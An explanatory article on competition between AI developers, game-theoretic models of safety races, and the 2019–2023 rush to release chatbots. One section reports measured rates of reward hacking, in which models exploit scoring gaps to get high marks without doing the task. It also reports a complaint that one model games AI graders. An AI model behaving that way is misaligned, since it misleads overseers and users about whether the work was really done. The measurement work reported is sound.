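# Competition between AI developers, governments' efforts to catch up, and caution in releasing models

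## What is meant by an AI race, and who is in it

An AI race is a contest to build more capable artificial intelligence than one's rivals, in which each competitor moves faster or takes more risk because it expects the others to do so. Writers on AI policy call this pattern race dynamics, and talk of a race has been more or less constant since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies can compete, even fiercely, without race dynamics. Two companies can sell competing products, undercut each other's prices and hire each other's staff, and each may still test its product for as long as it would have done alone.

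The contest is over frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability for their time. The companies that train them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek among others in China) are called frontier developers, or frontier labs. Some authors use "frontier" more narrowly. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023), writing with lawmakers in mind, define a frontier model as a highly capable one that might well have abilities that threaten public safety. They also warn that which models qualify can change, because better defences can take a model out of the category and more efficient algorithms lower the computing power that a dangerous model needs.

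A model can be some way off the frontier in the first sense and still worry a security agency. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, described an offline experiment with GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters and run it). GLM 5.3 was well behind the leading models at the time, but it broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, with no human help. A developer that trails its rivals therefore still needs to run the tests.

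### From the training run to the customer

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives a simplified account of how a developer makes one of these models. The developer builds a very large computer and uses it to pretrain the model, teaching it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of data. The developer then draws out particular abilities by prompting, further training on selected examples (fine-tuning), or rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning).

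Pachocki tracks pretraining with a score called log-perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text held back from its training, so lower is better. On OpenAI's main dataset, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. In 2026 the company's models fell below 0.8, and serious skill in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared at around that score. According to Pachocki, it was not at all clear beforehand that those skills would appear at that level. A developer can forecast a model's score and still not know what the model can do until somebody tests it, which seems to me the most important fact about the process for anyone thinking about caution.

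In pre-release testing, the developer or outsiders check a model before it goes into use. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to regulate frontier AI, lists duties that a regulator might impose around this stage: evaluating the model for dangerous capabilities, estimating how likely and how bad the main risks are, putting safety and security measures in place, and disclosing the results. Developers usually disclose results in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Several developers have also published a safety framework, their own rules for which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability.

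Developers can deploy a model more or less widely. In internal deployment, the developer's staff use the model for their own work, such as writing code or running research, whether or not customers ever get access. A restricted release gives the model only to selected organisations because of its risks. A public release makes it available to customers generally or puts its weights on the internet. Once others have copied the weights, the developer cannot recall them. In November 2026, Anthropic gave the same underlying model both a public and a restricted release. As the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported, all paying subscribers got Claude Fable 5.2, which had strong safeguards against misuse, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedicine had to apply for Mythos 5.2. Outside testers, including Britain's AI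 Security Institute and the evaluation group METR, examined the model before release.

A developer can be more or less careful at each of these points. It decides whether to start testing during training or at the end, and whether outsiders get weeks or days to test the model, in its finished form or an early version. It also decides whether its own engineers can use the model before the tests are complete, how widely to open access at first, and how frank and thorough to make the system card. Rivals and the public mostly see only the last few of these choices. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, estimated from OpenAI's perplexity chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best public model, scored about 0.76 and an unreleased internal model about 0.73. A company that holds such a model back from customers gives up some sales, but it may not slow its research at all if its researchers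 are using the model in the meantime.

### Three contests under one name

Companies compete with one another for customers, investors and researchers. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), for example, dates Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to 9 November, three new Google models to 10, 12 and 18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol to 17 November. OpenAI cut Astra's price by 20% from the previous version and aimed its advertising at Anthropic. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task, though the two scores did not cover quite the same set of tasks. Parekh put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's on its way to about $70 billion, with commitments to buy computing power of some $895 billion and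 $750 billion respectively. Revenue pays for the chips and salaries behind the next model, so a company that loses sales in one quarter can also have less to spend on developing its next model.

States compete for military and economic power through subsidies, export controls, electricity and access to chips. Bogaart and colleagues reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. How far that imbalance is reflected in the quality of the two countries' models is disputed.

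Governments are also trying to keep up with private firms, including firms in their own countries, but their goals differ from the firms' goals. A government wants to understand a new capability, regulate it, buy it or defend against it before the consequences arrive. In early December 2026, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #197*, three American cybersecurity and intelligence bodies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and the US government joined eight technology companies in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Zvi took the episode as a warning that AI will break things in ways nobody had considered in advance.

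It is easy to switch from one contest to another in the middle of an argument. An American executive may say that the company cannot wait because of China, when its sales department is worried about a recent launch by another American company. A government that wants to beat a foreign state has a reason to speed up the firms that its own regulators are struggling to keep up with. Each contest also needs its own evidence. OpenAI's price cut, for example, is good evidence of competition for customers, but it is not evidence about relations between Washington and Beijing.

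### The claim that rivalry makes releases less safe

The worry about AI races is that when one developer releases a strong model, its competitors have more to lose by waiting. Their managers then shorten checks or overrule the people who asked for more of them, and models reach the public with dangers or defects that longer testing would have caught. Each of these steps can happen without the next. A company might feel the pressure but change only its advertising, or it might cut its tests short and still release a harmless model.

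To show that a rival's launch gave a developer more to lose by waiting, one would want a release date that moved after the launch, plus documents or witnesses that give the launch as the reason. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) describes a case that comes close. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in mid-November 2025 and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then reportedly declared an internal "code red" and fast-tracked a model that came out on 11 December as GPT-5.2. Releases that are merely close together are much weaker evidence, because developers get new chips at around the same time, read the same research and answer to investors with their own schedules. The Hindustan Times linked Fable 5.2 to Anthropic's coming stock-market debut, which would have been a reason to launch in November even without competitors.

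GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days after Fable 5.2, but training a frontier model takes much longer than that. By the time a rival's launch becomes public, a developer can still change only the final tests, the safeguards and the announcement, so testing is the natural place to look for damage from racing. Two launches a week apart may also mean only that both projects were nearly finished anyway.

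Evidence that managers shortened or overruled checks would include how many days testers had, whether they tested the version that customers later got, whether the company published the system card on release day, and whether anyone inside the company objected and was overruled. Shorter testing alone doesn't show that competition was the cause. Automated tests now run faster, a small upgrade to a well-studied model needs less work than a new model, and a company may cut testing to save money or because it is overconfident. The most convincing comparison would be between two similar models from one developer that rushed only the one facing a competitor.

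Independent measurements are the best place to start in judging whether riskier models are being released. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI systems, measures how often models reward hack, or exploit a gap in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, 4.1% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 from SpaceXAI and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These companies sell into the same market, so the pressure they share cannot by itself explain such a wide spread. Skill and priorities inside each company must also matter a good deal.

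Even this measurement is less reliable than it looks. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi complained of reward hacking in the model that had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's test, and thought it particularly good at producing what an AI grader would like. The test's 25 scenarios may miss what users run into. Any comparison over time is also confounded because newer models can do more, and so can do more harm. Incidents could therefore rise even if developers were just as careful as before.

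Rivalry could also have the opposite effect. Zvi found that most of the feedback on Astra was negative, and a customer who dislikes a model's behaviour can switch to a competitor's at the same list price. A developer may argue that its release adds little danger if a rival already sells the same capability. That is sometimes true, but every company in the market can make the same argument about its rivals.

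### When haste counts as panic

People tend to call a decision "panic" when they dislike it. The word is more useful when three conditions are met: the company or government decided faster than it normally would on such matters, it had little evidence at the time, and it later reversed or regretted the decision itself. If it still defends a fast decision on little evidence years later, the decision is better described as haste. A slow decision that its maker regrets is an ordinary mistake.

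The last condition excludes anyone who panicked and was lucky. It can also include people who didn't panic, because people reverse sensible decisions when circumstances change. Without it, though, every emergency measure would qualify, including the ones that worked. A "code red" meets at most the condition of speed, and Buntz's article was written on launch day, too early to show regret.

The league tables of September 2026 illustrate how thin the evidence can be. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models by a composite of many tests, had Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ahead of OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra by 66 points to 61. Four days later it replaced some of the tests, and the scores became 57 and 55. Three days after that, with further tests added, the models were level at 53, as TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reported. Changes to the tests had erased the five-point lead within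 a week, so a manager at OpenAI who had cut a safety test to close it would have done so unnecessarily.

### The leaders in December 2026

At the start of December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI share the lead on most broad measures, with Google close behind or ahead depending on the test. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's capabilities index, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra then matched it. Epoch AI estimates that the top score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of progress. Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and GPT-6.2 Astra is three points behind. Zvi noted that the two tie at 62 when Fable runs one level below its most expensive setting. Kan,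 Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 specialist tasks but found it weak at software engineering. Ordinary users rank the models differently. In blind votes on the Arena website for the last week of November, tabulated in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1527 points, Meta's best model had 1512, Anthropic's 1507 and the best Chinese model 1488, and OpenAI had nothing in the top ten. No developer now has the kind of commanding lead that OpenAI once had. GPT-4 stayed on top of Epoch's index for roughly a year from March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no later model had stayed there much longer than three months.

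## How competition can reduce caution: models and a laboratory experiment

Game theorists have worked out when it would be sensible for a developer that understands the dangers to cut its safety work to keep up with a rival. Their models cannot show that any company has done so. The conditions depend on a few assumptions that differ from model to model: how much a developer minds losing, whether it can respond to what its rival does, and who bears the damage from a disaster.

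### How a narrow lead limits safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version in *AI & Society*, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

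A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's safe, successful AI as no better than a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which is worth about s − D, its chance of then avoiding a disaster. Overtaking pays when

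s − D > s(1 − e), or, rearranged, s > D/e.

The highest safety level the leader can maintain is therefore D/e, or complete safety if D/e is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues state this result without the intermediate step, but it follows from the algebra.

With a lead of D = 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80%. At e = 0.4 it chooses 0.5, and the probability falls to 50%. The runner-up then gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by letting the leader win and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 by overtaking, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader had chosen 0.7, the runner-up would have compared 0.42 with 0.5 and overtaken. At e = 0.2 or below, the leader can be completely safe. Neither developer is reckless or misinformed. When e is above 0.2, the leader takes less care than it would like because the runner-up would otherwise overtake it.

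D is measured in the same units as safety, so a lead of 0.2 means the second team must give up 0.2 of safety to draw level. The lead is therefore small when the teams are evenly matched, and also when skipping precautions adds a lot of speed. Armstrong and colleagues model the second possibility by drawing each team's capability at random from between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill decides the race and skipping precautions adds little. With n teams, the average lead is µ/(n + 1), so adding teams narrows it. When µ is below the level of enmity, e, the overall probability of disaster under full information is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), which rises with the number of teams and with enmity.

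The model's least expected result concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues solved it for teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
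| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, teams are always safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. Such a team must weigh a small gain in its chance of winning against a certain loss of safety if it wins. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a team that knows every team's capability takes risks when a rival is close.

The order of the other two rows can reverse, because full information is safer than private information when enmity is low and µ is small. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because the best of many teams is rarely weak. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

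The league tables of late 2026, in which several developers are nearly level and everybody can see it, resemble the conditions that are dangerous in this model. But the model assumes that each team chooses once, that the first AI decides the whole outcome, and that teams always give up a unit of progress for each unit of safety, whereas real developers release a new AI model every few months and see what the others do in between.

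### Repeated choices

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race as W rounds of development, in each of which a developer acts SAFE or UNSAFE. Acting safely costs c, while acting unsafely costs nothing and makes the developer s times as fast (s > 1). The faster developer takes a benefit b in each round, and whoever finishes first takes a much larger prize B. Developers that tie share the benefit or prize. An unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is p for a developer that is unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower for one that is unsafe in only some rounds. An unsafe developer may also be caught in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

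Han and colleagues simulate a population with three kinds of player. One always acts safely, another always acts unsafely, and the third starts safely and then copies its opponent's last move. Players tend to imitate strategies that earn more, so those strategies spread.

In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything else, so the prize alone is enough to reproduce the paper's two thresholds. Two safe developers split the prize B after W rounds, so each averages B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast, so each averages sB/(2W), but keeps it only with probability 1 − p. The pair is better off being safe if 1 > s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s.

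Safe development can spread by imitation only if it earns more than unsafe development against a mixture of opponents. When an unsafe developer meets a safe one, the unsafe developer takes the whole prize, worth sB/W a round if no setback occurs, and the safe one gets nothing. Safe development therefore earns more in total against one opponent of each kind only if 1 > 3s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

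If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development (s = 1.5), the thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the setback risk is above 78%, safe behaviour spreads without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, developers would all earn more if all were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe, so Han and colleagues see a case for regulation in this range. Below 33%, developers earn more by racing, and a rule against it would leave them worse off.

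That last conclusion depends on the model measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues checked that the thresholds hold when developers share one another's setbacks. If setbacks also hurt customers or bystanders, and welfare included those losses, safe development would become worthwhile at a risk below 33%.

The length of the race also matters. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, a prize of 10,000 and a 60% risk, unsafe players take over in a short race, while safe and copying players take over in a long one, where earnings along the way matter more than the prize. In some long races, Han and colleagues found that players took fewer risks than was best for them. A developer that believes the decisive breakthrough is a year away therefore has more reason to cut corners than one that expects decades of ordinary business, even if they face the same rival.

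### What people did in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, published July 2026) tested these ideas on people. The analysis covered 338 participants recruited online through Prolific, 44% from South Africa and 11% from Poland. Each played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, after seeing each other's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position.

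A Safe choice moved the player's company forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. A player who chose Safe earned 1 unit of experimental money if the opponent also chose Safe and 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so games averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split them. A player who won or tied could then lose all their earnings from the race to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

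These payoffs make a single Unsafe choice very tempting. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. A player who chooses Unsafe once, against an opponent who never does, ends half a step ahead and collects 110.4 units. Even in the 90% group, that player's risk of a setback is only 10%, so the expected payoff is still 99 units. If both players choose Unsafe throughout, each can expect about 7 units in the 90% group and 27 in the 60% group. In the 10% group, each can expect 61 units, slightly more than if both always chose Safe, so that group faced no real dilemma.

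The results supported neither of the two hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60% (the t statistic for the difference was −0.01). Their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a standard choice of gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. By the 2019 thresholds, safety should have spread on its own at 90% but not at 60%. People may have ignored the difference because they were tempted to get half a step ahead for a small extra risk.

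The result in the title comes from analyses the researchers devised after seeing those failures. They used 2,888 decisions from the second round onward to estimate how the odds of choosing Unsafe varied with the state of the race. The opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor. For a participant who was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. Participants who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more later, although this link was only marginally significant in the fullest model.

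The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, so a player who was behind was more likely to take the risk. This association was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out the first-round choice (p = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients add up to a slight association in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as causal, since each move depends on the whole history of the game.

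The experiment has two limitations as evidence about AI. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a dangerous model can hurt anyone. Every participant also had a rival with the same incentives, so without a group playing alone or for a smaller prize, the experiment cannot show how much caution people gave up because they were competing. It does support the claim that people respond to a rival's risky move with one of their own, but this evidence comes from strangers playing a short game for small stakes.

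### More firms, bigger prizes

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also studied the effect of the number of competitors, using a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that it ends in catastrophe. They found that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

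They also found that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical level. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each improve outcomes in some of the cases they studied.

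Gan (2026) tried to quantify competitive pressure in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts in every scientific field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three. Slower research gives safety knowledge time to build up but also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems.

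In Gan's model, three labs bound by one rule would accept an extra month of delay if it cut cumulative hazard by 0.25%, which is enough to compensate them for getting their money a month later. A lab that chooses for itself would require a cut of 8.3%, for two reasons. It bears only a third of the hazard that its speed adds to the industry, which triples the required cut to 0.75%. Delay also lowers its odds of winning the commercial prize, which adds 7.5 percentage points.

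With these numbers, racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish the takeoff in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximizes the labs' own joint payoff, they would put in 0.06%, take 69 months and run a risk of about 6%. A common rule that could delay arrival by at most a year would still leave the risk at 47%.

The share of the difference that comes from the contest for the prize depends on which cause is removed first. Removing only the contest lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the risk under the common rule. If labs first have to count all the hazard they create, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total fall. Because the two causes multiply each other, there is no single correct split. Gan reports the average of the two shares, 65%. With a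 racing risk of 25% instead of 75%, the average is 44%, and the contest is no longer the larger cause.

The calibration is also partly circular. Gan assumed that racing labs would use half their computing power for research, then set the strength of the contest to whatever would make them do so. This attributes to the contest everything that impatience and shared hazard don't explain. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents them as a scenario. If the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed behaviour. The percentages are therefore poor evidence of how strong commercial pressure is.

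The comparisons between policies are more informative. If one lab alone cuts its research to the coordinated level, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction achieved by a common rule. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk only to 54%, because the labs offset some of the extra safety by going faster. For the same reason, Gan expects labs to race as fast as before under the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

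Gan finds, surprisingly, that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published every capability finding immediately. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, equally capable teams have no lead and take no precautions. The labs in Gan's example are also equally capable, but none can gain a lead by moving faster, because its rivals get every advance at the same moment. Gan notes that in practice labs publish late and incompletely, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

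### When restraint can hold

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought he would. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that exchange and examines when two firms would really be in the position the two men described.

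In their model a firm's profit grows with its own technology and shrinks with its rival's. As long as either firm keeps developing, both face a risk of a disaster that ends all profits for good. A firm that stops keeps what it has already built, but cannot start again. If the disaster risk is lower than the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, each firm gains by continuing, whatever the other does, and trust makes no difference. If the risk is higher, a firm wants to stop, provided its rival stops too.

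One of their numerical examples makes the second case concrete. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25, the disaster rate is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. Their formulas then give a firm the following payoffs, in multiples of its current profit, if both firms make their choice once and keep to it:

| | Rival stops | Rival races on |
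|---|---|---|
| Firm stops | 10 | 0.74 |
| Firm races on | 1.67 | 1.18 |

Each firm does best by matching its rival, whether the rival stops or races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, neither firm wants to race if it trusts the other to stop. With the payoffs in this table, a firm should stop if it sees even a 5% chance that its rival will. The threshold is this low because the hazard is extreme, with a race having only a 37% chance of getting through one unit of time without disaster. If the hazard were smaller, a firm would need to be more confident that its rival would stop.

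Fudenberg and Koh show that the race always ends by a definite point if each firm immediately sees the other stop, because the first firm to stop knows that the other will follow. A delay in seeing this weakens that assurance, since the firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices. In the example, if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster, even though they are rational and would be far better off stopping.

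However, faster news doesn't always help. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. With slow news, the two can still agree to stop on the same date. As news gets faster, each is tempted to keep going until it sees that the other has really stopped. If the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units of time, the agreement breaks down and both race until disaster strikes. Below about 0.6, it becomes worthwhile for one firm to stop first and rely on the other to follow.

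*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms slow down, pause and resume, rather than only stop permanently. Safety research advances at its own constant speed, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of it. Firms that "pace" move only as fast as safety does. In one example, safety advances at half a firm's top speed. Two level firms that pace earn 0.40 for each unit of their starting profit rate, while two that race earn 0.345. Both patterns are equilibria. A firm with a slight lead that slows by itself, lets a racing rival catch up and then resumes earns 0.340, about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Two firms can therefore be stuck in a race that both would rather leave, even though slowing alone would reduce a firm's earnings only slightly.

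This in-between case requires a moderate risk. If the risk is low enough, firms won't pace permanently in any equilibrium of this kind. If it is high enough, a firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, so it is no longer an equilibrium for every firm to race. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain.

Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their progress. A new model stays internal for a fixed time before the rival can see it, and it earns money and creates danger only once it is deployed. At moderate levels of risk, pacing now survives only if the delay is short. Otherwise, a firm can secretly speed up and build a lasting lead before its rival finds out and starts racing. For example, a competitor would need to know about OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026, which one analyst estimated to be ahead of anything OpenAI was selling.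 Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to shorten the delay.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, whereas here it mostly makes restraint easier. In their earlier model, teams move only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can only respond by cutting its safety. Here firms move repeatedly and can respond to what they see, so a firm tempted to speed up has to consider how its rivals would react. Repeated moves are the more realistic assumption for AI developers, who watch one another constantly and release models every few months. The assumption would stop being more realistic if a single breakthrough gave one developer a lead that the others could never close.

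All of Fudenberg and Koh's results also assume that both firms know how large the danger is and agree about it, which is plainly not true of AI developers. A firm that thinks the risk is below the lower threshold has no reason to pace, however much it trusts its rival. The rival sees this and so has less reason to pace too.

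## ChatGPT and the rush to release rival chatbots, 2019 to 2023

Several of the companies that rushed out chatbots in 2023 had until then kept similar systems mostly private. Some worried about what people would do with the models, and others about bad press. A company that holds back a model only to protect its reputation will probably release it once a rival makes waiting more damaging than embarrassment.

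### Why developers held models back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly fluent text, but withheld the full version and the source code because it feared misuse. It gave a few news outlets a limited demo and released the model in stages over the rest of the year. According to Fortune (2025), many academic researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The newsletter article *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* attributes the decision to a policy team run by Jack Clark and says Dario Amodei led the team that built the model. Both later co-founded Anthropic.

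OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, so delaying the full release of GPT-2 cost it little money. Outsiders had no good way to tell whether the delay was caution or marketing. People were still arguing about it in 2025, when Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, accused the company of rewriting the history of its approach to safety.

Google held back for longer, for mixed reasons. It announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times investigation reprinted by Communications Today. In August 2022 Google let consumers try a limited version of a later system, LaMDA, through an experimental app. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* reported that employees knew a chatbot's single answer could expose Google to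 liability if it was harmful, and would leave less room for advertisements than a page of links. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company pushed her out in 2020, thought Google had been slow because it had too little business incentive to risk its reputation.

Meta was less patient and released its BlenderBot chatbot in August 2022. It left BlenderBot online after it made racist comments, though Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, later complained that making it safe had made it boring. In November Meta withdrew Galactica, a tool that summarised scientific research, but only after releasing it and facing three days of criticism for its inaccurate and sometimes biased answers.

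Anthropic's decision to delay Claude is the clearest case of a company holding a model back because of what its rivals might do. Years later, Amodei said in a podcast interview reported by NDTV that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. He said the company did not release it because doing so could have pushed others to launch their own models without proper safety checks. He also said that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI as a result, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. Amodei has an interest in making his company look good, but Anthropic did not launch Claude until March 2023, after ChatGPT had started the race Anthropic wanted to avoid.

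### Did fear of rivals hasten ChatGPT?

OpenAI may have felt that pressure even though Anthropic released nothing. In February 2023 the New York Times reported, citing people with knowledge of the company, that some OpenAI executives had worried that a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, and had also wanted user feedback to help improve GPT-4. The dates fit this account, since GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, yet in November OpenAI launched a chatbot built on the older GPT-3.5 instead of waiting a few months for the better model.

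People inside OpenAI, however, expected the launch to be small. Willison (2023) quotes an account in which many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't even notice that ChatGPT had come out. Others bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, predicted no more than one Twitter thread with 5,000 likes. These people did not think they were starting a competition for consumers worldwide. Still, a company can want to be first with a product it expects to be small, and releasing a modest research preview takes few resources.

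OpenAI published no detailed safety report with ChatGPT, though not necessarily because it was rushing. Its customers were already using GPT-3.5 widely, so the company may have thought there was little new to test. Fear of competitors probably affected the release date, but its influence is hard to separate from that of OpenAI's wish for feedback, and there is no good evidence that this fear led OpenAI to drop a planned check.

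Some outsiders suspect that OpenAI's staff had heard about Claude before its release. If so, Anthropic's restraint may not have eased their worries, because a rival that knows about an unreleased model but not its developer's plans may reasonably fear that it will launch soon. Anthropic had no way to reassure anyone that it would keep holding Claude back.

### Google's code red

ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Google's managers saw a threat to the company's $149 billion search business, and chief executive Sundar Pichai declared a "code red". Google reassigned several departments to work on new AI products, as ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* reported. A New York Times report of January 2023, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, describes what followed. Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, a panel of senior executives called the Advanced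 Technology Review Council met to discuss products. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, came back for several meetings in December 2022 and approved plans to add chatbot features to search. Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023.

The New York Times also saw a slide presentation in which Google laid out how it would speed up the approval of AI products. A process called the "Green Lane" would push the employees who reviewed products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. Teams that developed AI would find ways to conduct their own reviews. The company would also "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing AI. Altman replied on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models grew more powerful.

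The Green Lane alone is weak evidence of a lower standard, because a faster review can be just as strict. The slides contain more direct evidence. Google prioritized accuracy, safety and the removal of misinformation for the search chatbot, but for other products it would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them, for example by blocking certain words. The main risks it listed were copyright, privacy and antitrust, which suggests that its managers were thinking at least as much about lawsuits as about harm to users.

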